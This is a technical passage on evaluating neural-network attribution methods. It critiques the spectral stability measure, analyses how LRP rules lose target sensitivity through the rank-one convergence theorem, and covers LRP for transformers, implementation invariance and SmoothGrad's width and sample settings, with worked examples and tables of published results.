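where the $u_k$ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_k$. Multiplying by $y$ gives one part of the map for each singular value. The parts add up to the whole map, and one can display each as a heatmap.

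For the second matrix in the table, the split is

$$(0.9,\, 0.1) = (0.5,\, 0.5) + (0.4,\, -0.4), \qquad (0.1,\, 0.9) = (0.5,\, 0.5) + (-0.4,\, 0.4).$$

The first part, which belongs to $\sigma_1$, is the same for both classes. The second contains everything that distinguishes them.

Maeß and colleagues split LRP maps for the class "paddle" into four parts, one each for the first singular value, values 2 to 10, values 11 to 100, and the rest. With a higher γ, more of the map came from the leading singular values, whose parts were also less noisy. They suggest that the split can separate the main factors in an explanation from secondary effects or noise. In the small example, however, deleting the smaller part as noise would leave a map that ignores the target.

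### The cost of computing the SSM

Once the matrix has been computed, the SSM takes little additional computation. The sensitivity term is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so it can be computed without finding any singular values. To find $\sigma_1$, one can start with a random vector and multiply it repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose until it settles in the direction of greatest stretch. Each step takes time proportional to the number of entries, about 150 million for a standard ImageNet network, and the method takes more steps when $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are close.

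Building the matrix can take much more computation. Shapley value sampling, which removes features in random order and records how the output changes, produces the maps for all classes at once because every run of the model returns all the outputs. LRP requires a backward pass for each class, and SmoothGrad requires one for each noisy copy in each class. With 1,000 classes and ten copies, SmoothGrad takes 10,000 backward passes per image, or a million for 100 images.

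Myana and colleagues give a similar figure for ordinary stability tests. Testing a path-based method such as integrated gradients on 100 images, with 50 perturbations each and 200 steps along the path, takes a million evaluations. The spectral approach therefore saves a lot of computing time on a ten-class problem, but may not on ImageNet.

### Scores on ImageNet and MNIST

Maeß and colleagues tested two image classifiers on 100 images each. The first, VGG-16, was trained on ImageNet and has the correct class among its top five predictions for 90% of images. The second was an 11-layer network with 98% accuracy on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They made it deeper than the task requires so that it would be hard to explain.

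SmoothGrad used ten noisy copies, and integrated gradients used ten steps from a black image. LRP was run with several values of γ, and SmoothGrad with several smoothing widths. Shapley value sampling was left out of the ImageNet experiment because it required too much computation.

They also scored the maps with two existing measures. Pixel-flipping removes the highest-scoring pixels, here up to 5% of the image, and measures the area under the curve of the model's output, which is small if the output falls quickly. Entropy measures how widely the absolute scores are spread over the image. Both should be low, whereas the SSM should be high. The table gives the median over the images at whichever setting was best for each measure:

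| Network | Method | SSM | Pixel-flipping | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | LRP | 1.24 | 4.81 | 10.99 |
| ImageNet | SmoothGrad | 1.31 | 4.81 | 11.38 |
| ImageNet | Integrated gradients | 1.26 | 5.03 | 11.14 |
| MNIST | LRP | 1.18 | 3.53 | 4.61 |
| MNIST | SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 5.10 | 5.80 |
| MNIST | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 4.58 | 4.60 |
| MNIST | Shapley value sampling | 1.18 | 3.49 | 4.60 |

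On ImageNet, the SSM and entropy rank the three methods in opposite orders, while pixel-flipping ranks integrated gradients last and the other two equally. The SSM and pixel-flipping agree more closely on MNIST, where both rank LRP and Shapley value sampling highest. The best settings for LRP and SmoothGrad also depend on the measure.

### How to read a score near 1

Several problems follow from the definition of the SSM. Except where a source is named, the arguments about them in the rest of this section are deductions, not published findings.

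The square of the SSM is the stable rank, a standard quantity in linear algebra. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) describes it as a measure of how collinear a matrix's rows and columns are. The stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, which cannot exceed the number of outputs. The SSM therefore ranges from 1 to about 31.6 for 1,000 classes, and from 1 to about 3.2 for ten. All the reported scores are close to the minimum of 1. The ImageNet scores correspond to stable ranks of 1.5 to 1.7, as if the 1,000 maps contained fewer than two independent patterns.

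For two columns of equal length with a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SSM}^2 = \frac{2}{1 + |\rho|} .$$

Because of the absolute value, identical maps and opposite maps both score 1. This is the main reason the third matrix in the earlier table, whose columns have a cosine similarity of −0.92, scores only 1.02. When many columns have equal length and the same pairwise similarity $\rho$, the squared SSM is roughly $1/\rho$. Under these assumptions, the ImageNet scores would correspond to similarities of about 0.58 to 0.65 between the maps for different classes.

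An accurate explanation may also score low. The linear model's gradient-times-input maps show exactly what the model does, but their SSM is only 1.08. A method that always returned (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B would score 1.41, the maximum for two classes. On ImageNet, a method that put the entire score for class $c$ on pixel $c$ would reach 31.6, about 24 times the best published result, without using the image or the model.

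### Two factors tied by arithmetic

The sensitivity term does not measure target sensitivity by itself, because it depends only on the lengths of the columns and not on the angles between them. Suppose a method gives both classes the column (2.9, −1.9). Switching the target changes nothing, yet the sensitivity term is 4.90, the same as for the third matrix, whose columns are nearly opposite. Dividing by $\sigma_1$, which does depend on the angles, distinguishes the two matrices and gives an SSM of 1 for the identical columns.

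The two factors are also closely linked, because the sensitivity term includes $\sigma_1$ and so can never be smaller than $\sigma_1$. On ImageNet, where the best median SSM is 1.31, the term is typically at most about 31% larger than $\sigma_1$. A change of setting that halves $\sigma_1$ therefore doubles spectral stability and roughly halves the sensitivity term. The two curves plotted against γ will look like a trade-off almost regardless of how the maps for different classes compare.

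### Maps that sum to nearly zero

Dividing each map by its sum causes a more serious problem. Suppose the map for A is (1, 1) and the map for B is (1, −0.9). Their cosine similarity is 0.05, so they are almost unrelated. But their sums are 2 and 0.1, so dividing by them gives the columns (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9). The second column is 19 times as long as the first and dominates the matrix, so the SSM is 1.00. If we scaled both maps to length 1 instead, the SSM would be 1.38.

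This can easily happen in a real network. A complete LRP map sums to the class's logit, and among 1,000 classes, a few will often have logits near zero. The SSM can then depend mostly on the class whose logit is closest to zero, which is rarely a class anyone wants explained.

An extreme case shows how strong the effect is. Give each of 1,000 classes an independent map of pure noise, centred on zero. In an image with 150,528 input values, these maps are almost exactly at right angles, so one might expect an SSM near the ceiling of 31.6. But their sums are scattered around zero. If the absolute sums are evenly spaced at $\delta, 2\delta, 3\delta$ and so on, the columns after the longest are ½, ⅓, ¼ as long as it, and

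$$\mathrm{SSM}^2 \approx 1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots \approx 1.64 .$$

This gives an SSM of 1.28. With random spacing, the squared SSM has a median of about $1 + \pi^2/16$, so the median SSM is about 1.27. The published ImageNet scores of 1.24, 1.26 and 1.31 are all within 0.04 of this value.

An SSM of about 1.3 is compatible both with maps that have nothing in common and with maps that have a similarity of about 0.6, so the published maps are not necessarily noise. The ranking of the three methods on ImageNet therefore provides little evidence about their target sensitivity.

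The scores of 1.00 on MNIST are harder to explain this way. With ten unrelated maps and randomly scattered sums, the median would be well above 1. So the maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were probably almost the same for every digit, up to scale and sign, unless one class's sum was nearly always close to zero.

Known properties of the stable rank also suggest this weakness. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can change its stable rank drastically. Dividing the maps by their sums is such a multiplication. The paper also shows that part of a matrix can have a higher stable rank than the whole. In the example with evenly spaced sums, leaving out only the class with the longest column would raise the SSM from 1.28 to 1.61.

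*ARIA* (2026), which evaluates methods for tracing a music model's outputs to its training data, suggests a partial remedy. It uses a matrix with one column of scores per query and tests whether different queries get different scores. One of its measures divides each squared singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values. For the largest singular value, the resulting share equals one divided by the squared SSM, so the ImageNet scores correspond to shares of 58% to 65%.

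But *ARIA* also reports the average absolute correlation between pairs of columns, which does not depend on the columns' lengths. In a redistribution matrix, a high share with a low correlation would show that one oversized column caused the high share, while high values of both would suggest that the maps are alike.

Scaling every map to length 1 would also prevent oversized columns, but the matrix would no longer redistribute exactly the amount in $y$. The 1,000 noise maps would then have an SSM of about 29, close to the ceiling. Because this version would give noise a high score, like the difference tests in the previous section, it would need the same kind of comparison with slightly altered inputs.

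### The size of a map and its change between inputs

Spectral stability can be low even when the maps never change with the input. Consider a model with the logits

$$S_A = 2.9x_1 - 1.9x_2, \qquad S_B = -1.9x_1 + 2.9x_2 .$$

Its gradient maps form the third matrix in the earlier table at every input. Their spectral stability is nevertheless only 0.21.

The opposite error is possible too. Suppose a method returns (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B at one input, then swaps the two maps at a neighbouring input. The spectral stability is 1 at both inputs, the highest possible value for a 2 by 2 redistribution matrix, although both maps have changed completely.

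A small $\sigma_1$ loosely limits how much the maps can change between inputs, since two maps with small norms cannot be far apart. But spreading a map's scores more evenly reduces its norm when their sum is fixed. The uniform map has the highest possible spectral stability, about 12.3 for an ImageNet network with 150,528 input values. A map that correctly concentrates on a small object will have much lower spectral stability.

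$\sigma_1$ directly limits how far the map moves when $y$ changes but the matrix stays the same. Maeß and colleagues similarly describe low stability as variation under small perturbations of the output. However, changing the input also changes the matrix, and they did not perturb inputs to check whether spectral stability predicts the resulting change in the maps.

Myana and colleagues also infer stability from single maps, using two methods that estimate image noise. They reason that noise and instability both come from irregular gradients. Unlike Maeß and colleagues, they also ran perturbation tests, so readers can compare the noise estimates with direct measurements of stability. They warn that low noise does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

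### A matrix framework that perturbs inputs

*A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (Katende, 2026) also relates singular values to the stability of attributions. It uses the Jacobian, which contains the gradient of every logit. These are the same gradient maps as in a redistribution matrix, but they are not divided by their sums.

Katende combines the size of the Jacobian with three quantities related to training into one index, and states that this index limits how fast any sufficiently smooth function of the Jacobian can change with the input. Katende correctly bounds the change in the model's output, then applies the same argument to attribution maps. The argument fails there because a map's stability depends on how the Jacobian changes, not on its size. The function $\max(0, x - 1)$ from the stability section is a counterexample, since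 its gradient never exceeds 1 but jumps at $x = 1$.

The experiments are more useful here because they do perturb the inputs. For each test image, Katende measured the average change in the predicted class's gradient map under small random perturbations. On MNIST and CIFAR, this change correlated only weakly with the spectral entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are nearly equal, and with the ratio of the largest singular value to the median.

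Katende also trained networks with a penalty on their singular values, and the table compares them with networks trained without it. The last column gives a distance between the distributions of attribution maps under perturbation, where lower means more stable.

| Data | Penalty | Spectral entropy | Largest / median singular value | Distance under perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 3.101 | 1.183 | 220 |
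| CIFAR-10 | yes | 3.102 | 1.124 | 51 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 3.900 | 1.270 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 3.901 | 1.260 | 14 |

The distance fell by more than two-thirds on both data sets, while spectral entropy hardly changed. Part of the fall may reflect smaller gradients. Even so, spectral entropy, which summarizes the singular values at single inputs, captured little of the difference in measured stability.

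The ratios in the table also allow a rough comparison with the SSM. If the largest of ten singular values is only 1.183 times the median, the stable rank must be at least 3.9, which corresponds to an SSM of about 2.0. For CIFAR-100, the minimum SSM is 5.6. Both are well above the scores of 1.24 to 1.31 on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has more classes and thus a higher ceiling. The networks and data differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but the gap is consistent with division by the sums pushing the SSM towards 1. Computing the SSM for the same maps with and without that division would show whether it does.

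## Testing layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP is a family of methods, and the rule used in each layer largely determines how stable the maps are and how much they depend on the target. The rules differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions. Keeping these contributions tends to make the maps noisy, while dropping them can make the maps for all classes nearly identical up to scale.

### Four rules on one neuron

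Suppose three units with activations (2, 1, 3) feed a neuron through the weights (3, 4, −3). Their contributions are 6, 4 and −9, so the neuron's value is 1. Let its relevance also be 1. Write $z_i$ for the contributions, $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ for their positive and negative parts, $p = 10$ for the positive total and $n = 9$ for the size of the negative total.

| Rule | Share passed to input $i$ | Scores | Sum of absolute scores |
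|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $z_i / (p - n)$ | 6, 4, −9 | 19 |
| z⁺ | $z_i^+ / p$ | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1 |
| αβ, with α = 2 and β = 1 | $\alpha z_i^+ / p + \beta z_i^- / n$ | 1.2, 0.8, −1 | 3 |
| γ, with γ = 0.3 | $(z_i + \gamma z_i^+) / ((1 + \gamma)p - n)$ | 1.95, 1.3, −2.25 | 5.5 |

Under every rule, the scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. Under the basic rule, the scores are large but almost cancel. The z⁺ rule passes relevance only to inputs with positive contributions. The αβ rule scales the positive and negative parts separately, with α − β = 1, so the absolute scores here add up to α + β whatever the weights. The γ rule matches the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows.

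### How the rule affects stability and target sensitivity

The function $\max(0, x - 1)$ from the stability section shows the effect on stability. Treat the −1 as the contribution of a constant input. Above the kink at $x = 1$, the γ-rule gives $x$ the score

$$R(x) = \frac{(1 + \gamma)\,x}{(1 + \gamma)\,x - 1}\,(x - 1).$$

Under the basic rule, this equals $x$, so the score jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink. With any positive γ, the score rises continuously from 0, because the neuron's relevance goes to zero at the kink while the denominator does not. The slope just above the kink is $(1 + \gamma)/\gamma$, which is 201 for γ = 0.005, 26 for γ = 0.04 and 4.3 for γ = 0.3. Under the z⁺ rule, the slope is 1.

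A second small network shows the effect on target sensitivity. It has three hidden units and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1),$$

$$S_A = h_1 - h_2, \qquad S_B = h_1 - h_3 .$$

When the inputs are not negative, $S_A$ is simply $x_1$ and $S_B$ is $x_2$. At the input (1, 1), the rules give these maps:

| Rule | Map for A | Map for B | Cosine similarity |
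|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| γ = 0.3 | (0.81, 0.19) | (0.19, 0.81) | 0.44 |
| γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.80 |
| z⁺ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The basic rule gives the correct maps. The z⁺ rule gives both classes the same map, although the classes depend on different inputs. It sends all the relevance through $h_1$, which the classes share, and none through $h_2$ and $h_3$, which distinguish them.

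### The rank-one theorem

In a deep network, the z⁺ rule can make the maps for different classes alike even when the classes do not share a single dominant unit. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved a theorem in *When Explanations Lie* that explains why. The rule passes relevance down through each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries, so the map is the product of these matrices applied to the relevance at the output.

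The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ of bounded size, none of which has a column of zeros. The sequence must approach a limit, and that limit must not have a zero column or two columns at right angles to each other. The proof in the appendix also excludes limits with a column that has only one nonzero entry. Under these conditions, the product converges to a matrix of rank one:

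$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = u\,v^\top .$$

Multiplying this matrix by any output relevance $r$ gives $u\,(v^\top r)$. The target affects only the number $v^\top r$, so the map for every target is $u$ up to scale and sign.

The proof is geometric. The columns of $A_1$ lie in a cone. Multiplying by $A_2$ produces new columns that are non-negative weighted sums of the old ones, so they stay in the cone. Each further matrix either shrinks the cone or leaves it unchanged. Sixt and colleagues formalize this by tracking the smallest cosine similarity between any two columns. It never decreases and cannot exceed 1, so it converges. Outside the excluded cases, a limit below 1 would require it to keep growing by at least a fixed factor, which is impossible, so the limit is 1.

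The cone can shrink quickly. If every layer has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

the maps for the two targets have a cosine similarity of 0.72 after one layer, 0.95 after two and 0.9998 after five. Sixt and colleagues also simulated products of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns were identical up to rounding error.

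A real network has finitely many layers, so the theorem does not guarantee that its maps are identical, but the inequality behind the shrinking cone still holds at every layer. Convolutions slow the convergence because each one mixes only neighbouring positions. A convolution that covers a single position does not mix positions, so the relevance converges separately at each one. The target can then still change how much relevance each region receives, even if it no longer changes the pattern within a region.

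The argument fails when the matrices have negative entries, because subtracting one column from another can produce a vector outside the cone. The argument therefore does not apply to the basic rule.

### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 validation images. In the random-logit test, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. In one example on VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical.

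The scores near 1 are strong evidence against the converging rules, but the lower scores are weaker evidence for the other methods, because noise also lowers SSIM.

A second test measures where information about the target is lost. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, propagated both back through the network and measured their cosine similarity at each layer. They repeated this with five random vectors per image. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified backward rule they tested except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺ rule was within one millionth of 1.

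The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although it passes on some negative relevance. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

In convolutional layers, the test compares the two vectors at each position separately, so it cannot detect whether the target shifts relevance from one part of the image to another. A similarity of 0.99 means the local pattern is fixed, but the map as a whole may still depend on the target.

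### Remedies and how far they work

One common remedy is to use different rules in different layers. Sixt and colleagues tested a version with the basic rule in the dense layers near the output and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. When they randomised the weights of VGG-16, the maps changed, but mostly in the strength of each region. The dense layers still influenced this coarse scaling, and convergence began at the first layer that used the αβ rule.

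The remedy did not prevent global convergence on ResNet-50. That network has only one dense layer, and its last convolutional stage works on a 7-by-7 grid, where a few convolutions are enough to mix most of the image.

Contrastive LRP subtracts a second map from the first. The second map starts from all the other classes instead of the target:

$$R_{\text{contrast}} = \max\!\big(0,\; N(R^{c}) - N(R^{\neg c})\big),$$

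where $N$ divides a map by its sum. This removes whatever the two maps share, so the result looks more specific to the class. Sixt and colleagues argue that the convergence remains, though they support this with reasoning and an example image and do not give a score.

In the two-unit example above, the maps after five layers are about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so subtracting the second from the first leaves only (0.01, −0.01) before the formula sets negative values to zero. The signs are correct, but the differences are about 2% of the size of the scores in either map. In a larger network, the pattern that shrinks most slowly would dominate these differences, so the contrastive maps for many classes could again look alike.

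A related method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, introduces negative entries only in the final layer. This makes the maps more class-specific, but Sixt and colleagues expect the benefit to disappear if the network has additional dense layers below it.

The remaining option is to carry negative relevance through the whole network. DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance but lets each contribute to the other through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. This is their best evidence about the cause because it changes only one part of the method. They recommend propagating negative relevance much as DeepLIFT does, but the noisy maps for α = 5 show that the amount propagated and how it is handled also matter.

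### Why converging rules can still pass a grid test

The random-logit results seem to contradict the image-grid tests of Rao and colleagues, in which the z⁺ rule did well and very small values of γ did poorly. Setting γ to 0.1 or 0.25 also did well, on both VGG19 and ResNet-152.

The results are compatible because their configuration used the ε-rule in the dense layers. Suppose the relevance just above the convolutional layers is +5 in the target's cell and −2 in another cell. The z⁺ rule passes the +5 down as positive scores and the −2 as negative scores. The grid score ignores negative scores, so it is nearly perfect even if the pattern within each cell is the same for every class.

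LRP with a large γ can thus be target-sensitive when two classes appear in different parts of an image, but insensitive when both could describe the same object. For example, it can separate a dog from a cat on the other side of the picture, but it may give "husky" and "malamute" almost the same map. The good result on ResNet-152 is harder to reconcile with the global convergence that Sixt and colleagues describe for ResNet-50. The grids are twice as wide and high as a normal input, so the classes are further apart in the last layers, which may make them easier to separate.

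### A bound for the γ-rule

Maeß and colleagues derived how much the γ-rule can enlarge relevance in one layer. For a neuron with relevance 1, the positive scores add up to $(1 + \gamma)p$ and the negative ones to $-n$, both divided by $(1 + \gamma)p - n$. The sum of the absolute scores is therefore

$$\frac{(1 + \gamma)p + n}{(1 + \gamma)p - n} = 1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}, \qquad c = \frac{n}{p} .$$

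The ratio $c$ is below 1 for every active ReLU neuron. It is close to 1 when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The neuron at the start of this section has $c = 0.9$, which gives these factors:

| γ | Factor for one layer | Bound for five such layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | about 2.5 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | about 5,000 |
| 1 | 2.6 | about 130 |

The neuron with the largest $c$ determines a layer's factor. The product of all the layers' factors is an upper limit on the sum of the absolute scores in the map, relative to the relevance at the output. Much of the reduction occurs at small values of γ, and the factor approaches 1 as γ grows.

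The bound is very loose when γ is small because it assumes that all the relevance reaches the neuron with the worst cancellation. Under the basic rule, a neuron's relevance equals its activation times its gradient, so a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel usually has little relevance to pass on.

More importantly, the bound limits the size of a map, not how much the map changes when the input does. The kink example above addresses that change directly, but only for one neuron. *Playing the network backward* reports perturbation tests on whole networks, in which maps from the γ-rule changed little more than half as much as maps from the ε-rule. The γ-rule therefore does appear to make LRP more stable.

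### The γ sweep

In example heatmaps from Maeß and colleagues, γ = 0.005 gives noisy, irregular maps that differ clearly between classes. At γ = 0.3, the noise is almost gone, but some of the differences between classes are lost too. At γ = 0.04, which they call a "sweet spot", the maps have little noise and still look class-specific.

Their measurements cover 11 values of γ on ImageNet and 80 on MNIST. In both cases, spectral stability rose with γ, while their sensitivity term fell. The best value of γ depends on the measure:

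| Measure | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SSM | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On ImageNet, the setting that Maeß and colleagues describe as less class-specific scores better on pixel-flipping. The two findings are compatible because a map can highlight pixels that matter to the prediction without distinguishing them from pixels that matter to other classes.

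The fall in the sensitivity term is weak evidence that the maps become less sensitive to the target, since the term also falls when all the maps become shorter. The rank-one theorem is a better reason to expect such a loss, because the γ-rule approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. But the theorem does not show at which γ the loss becomes serious.

The value 0.04 should not be treated as a general recommendation, because the same γ can have quite different effects depending on the set-up. On VGG-16, Maeß and colleagues used the γ-rule only in the first three blocks, with a special rule for pixels in the first layer. Rao and colleagues used it in every convolutional layer except the first.

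### The alignment account

More recently, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain why some backward rules ignore the upper layers in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They observe that the z⁺ rule, Guided Backpropagation and a few related methods all discard negative terms during the backward pass, leaving a sum of weight vectors from active neurons. These vectors tend to point in the direction of the layer's input, so relevance becomes more like the activations at each layer, and finally more like the image.

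They proved that in a network with one hidden layer, enough units, and random weights with no preferred direction, the map is approximately the input, regardless of the target. In trained networks, the maps resemble the input less and mostly keep the edges of the main object.

This account covers Guided Backpropagation, to which the rank-one theorem does not apply. Zheng and colleagues claim that it also predicts the behaviour of the z⁺ rule better than the rank-one account does. They kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in the linear layer and only the first row and column of each kernel in the convolutional layers. These deletions changed the maps far more than randomising the weights did. Zheng and colleagues argue that the rank-one account is wrong here because it predicts that the maps will stay the same whatever happens to the upper layers.

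That reading of the theorem seems too strong. Sixt and colleagues expect convergence in convolutional networks to be partly local, so the upper layers can still determine which regions receive relevance. Deleting nearly all the inputs to a dense layer leaves only a few positions through which relevance can pass, so the map should change.

The two accounts fit together reasonably well. The rank-one theorem explains why different targets produce the same map, and alignment may explain why that map looks like an object's outline.

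Zheng and colleagues mostly changed weights and did not switch the target class. In their closest experiment to a target test, they started the backward pass from either the strongest 10% or the weakest 10% of the active units in a layer. The resulting maps differed noticeably for low layers, but the difference vanished for high layers. If the starting units in a high layer hardly matter, the target class probably has little effect either.

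### Averages of LRP maps

Averaging LRP maps over several altered copies of an image is another way to reduce noise. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied how many copies this requires. If the relevance at the output adds up to 1, every score under the z⁺ rule lies between 0 and 1. For the αβ rule in a network of $L$ layers, the range is at most

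$$2^{L-1}\,(1 + 2\beta)\,(1 + \beta)^{L-1} .$$

Neither range depends on the size of the weights, but the corresponding limit for the gradient does. A smaller range guarantees that the average settles sooner. But for β = 1 and 16 layers, the formula gives about 3.2 billion, so the guarantee is useful only for the z⁺ rule.

Binder and colleagues compared the averages of two separate sets of copies, using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise and 25 copies per set. Each figure is the median distance between the gradient averages divided by the median distance between the LRP averages, so a value above 1 favours LRP.

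| Rule | Raw maps | Maps scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | 447 | 2.2 |
| αβ, β = 1 | 69 | 1.0 |

Most of LRP's apparent advantage comes from its smaller scores. After scaling, the z⁺ rule still does better than the gradient, while the αβ rule has no advantage in this setting. With 100 copies, its ratio rises to 1.3.

The test measured how much an averaged map varies between random sets of copies, which is related to stability but not the same. It did not include a second target. The z⁺ rule performed best, but it also converges fastest to a single map for all classes, so part of its advantage may come from ignoring the upper layers. The γ values tested, 100 and 1,000, are also close to the z⁺ limit.

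### LRP for transformers

Transformers need additional rules because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Each attention head computes weights $A$ from two sets of vectors, the queries and keys, and applies them to a third, the values $V$. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the other main component, the feed-forward blocks.

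You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared two later versions. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP gives half to the values and half to the attention weights. It then passes the second half back through the softmax function with the rule

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i \Big( R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k} \Big),$$

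where $Z_i$ is the attention score before the softmax. Finally, it splits the result between queries and keys.

The subtraction in this rule can produce negative relevance, so the rank-one theorem does not apply to AttnLRP in general. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) accordingly computes AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient, in a single backward pass. Convergence should become a risk again if the linear layers use the z⁺ rule or a large γ, particularly with CP-LRP.

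You et al. measured faithfulness by removing one word at a time and correlating the change in the output with the attribution map. On short film reviews, CP-LRP reached a correlation of 0.52 and AttnLRP 0.22. On longer reviews, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. You et al. attribute the difference mainly to the softmax rule, whose linear approximation can miss the effect of removing a word completely.

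A more recent method, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), reuses this treatment of the softmax. It starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and propagates it down through the network with the activations held fixed. Each step is linear in that vector, so propagating the difference between the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" gives exactly the difference between their two maps. Contrastive explanations therefore take little compute.

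Jantsch and colleagues tested faithfulness on the language model Llama-3.1-8B by deleting either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others and recording the probability of the correct answer. On a question-answering data set, their method scored 74.8, integrated gradients scored 61.6, and a simple average of the last token's attention weights scored 72.4. Those attention weights are the same whichever token one chooses to explain, so a map with no target sensitivity came close to the best result. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of target sensitivity.

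### Dependence on how the network is written

LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the term "implementation invariance" for the requirement that such networks get identical maps. Gradients meet this requirement because the chain rule gives the same derivative however one divides a function into steps. LRP's rules depend on the intermediate values, which can differ between the two networks.

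Target sensitivity under the z⁺ rule depends partly on how a network is written, as the network with three hidden units from earlier in this section shows. For non-negative inputs, one could replace it with $S_A = x_1$ and $S_B = x_2$. The z⁺ maps would then be (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, instead of (0.5, 0.5) for both classes. The original network assigns half of A's relevance to $x_2$, which has no influence on A. Rao and colleagues likewise warn that pixels without any influence can receive high scores in a suitably rewritten network.

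The rules for transformers have the same problem. You et al. illustrate this with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the point (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the scores are (6, 6, 12), and if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they are (12, 6, 6).

You and colleagues also built two attention networks without the softmax function that shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. On images of digits, the two networks' maps had a correlation of 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1 for integrated gradients. Invariance alone did not make integrated gradients faithful, since its maps had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing single pixels. The corresponding correlations for the two networks' AttnLRP maps were 0.07 and −0.07.

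This dependence makes LRP results harder to compare across software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), for instance, describes a version that follows the graph of operations recorded by an automatic-differentiation library. This makes LRP easier to apply to new architectures, but two ways of coding the same layer may produce different graphs.

For convolutional networks, a partial solution is to rewrite the model in a standard form before applying LRP. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) calls this "canonization". It typically means merging each batch-normalisation layer with a neighbouring convolution, which leaves the model's output unchanged. You et al. point out that canonization does not fix LRP's rules for attention. They suggest treating larger attention blocks as single units, but have not built or tested such a method.

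## Testing SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad has two settings, the smoothing width $s$ and the number of noisy copies $n$. The map explains a blurred version of the model if $s$ is too large, and random noise remains in the map if $n$ is too small. Increasing $n$ reduces this noise but doesn't correct the blurring caused by a large $s$.

### Width and number of samples

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that, with infinitely many noisy copies, SmoothGrad's average equals the coefficients of the linear model that best fits the output on those copies. The average therefore describes how the output changes over a region around the input, which may differ from how it changes at the input itself.

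With a finite number of copies, the map also has a sampling error. If $v$ is the mean squared distance between the gradient at one noisy copy and the exact average, the root-mean-square error of an average over $n$ copies is

$$\sqrt{v / n}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many copies. Binder and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this rate, in which the constant depends on the largest gradient in the network.

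The function $\max(0, x - 1)$ shows both errors. Its gradient at $x = 1.2$ is 1, and the exact SmoothGrad score is the share of noisy copies of the input that fall above the kink at $x = 1$.

| Width $s$ | Exact score at 1.2 | Sampling error at 1.2 with 50 copies | Steepest slope of the exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

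Averaging the gradient over wider noise produces a map that changes more slowly with the input, but the map is further from the gradient itself, and here its sampling error is also larger. Widening the noise without averaging more noisy copies can therefore make the exact map more stable but the sampled estimate that a user sees less stable.

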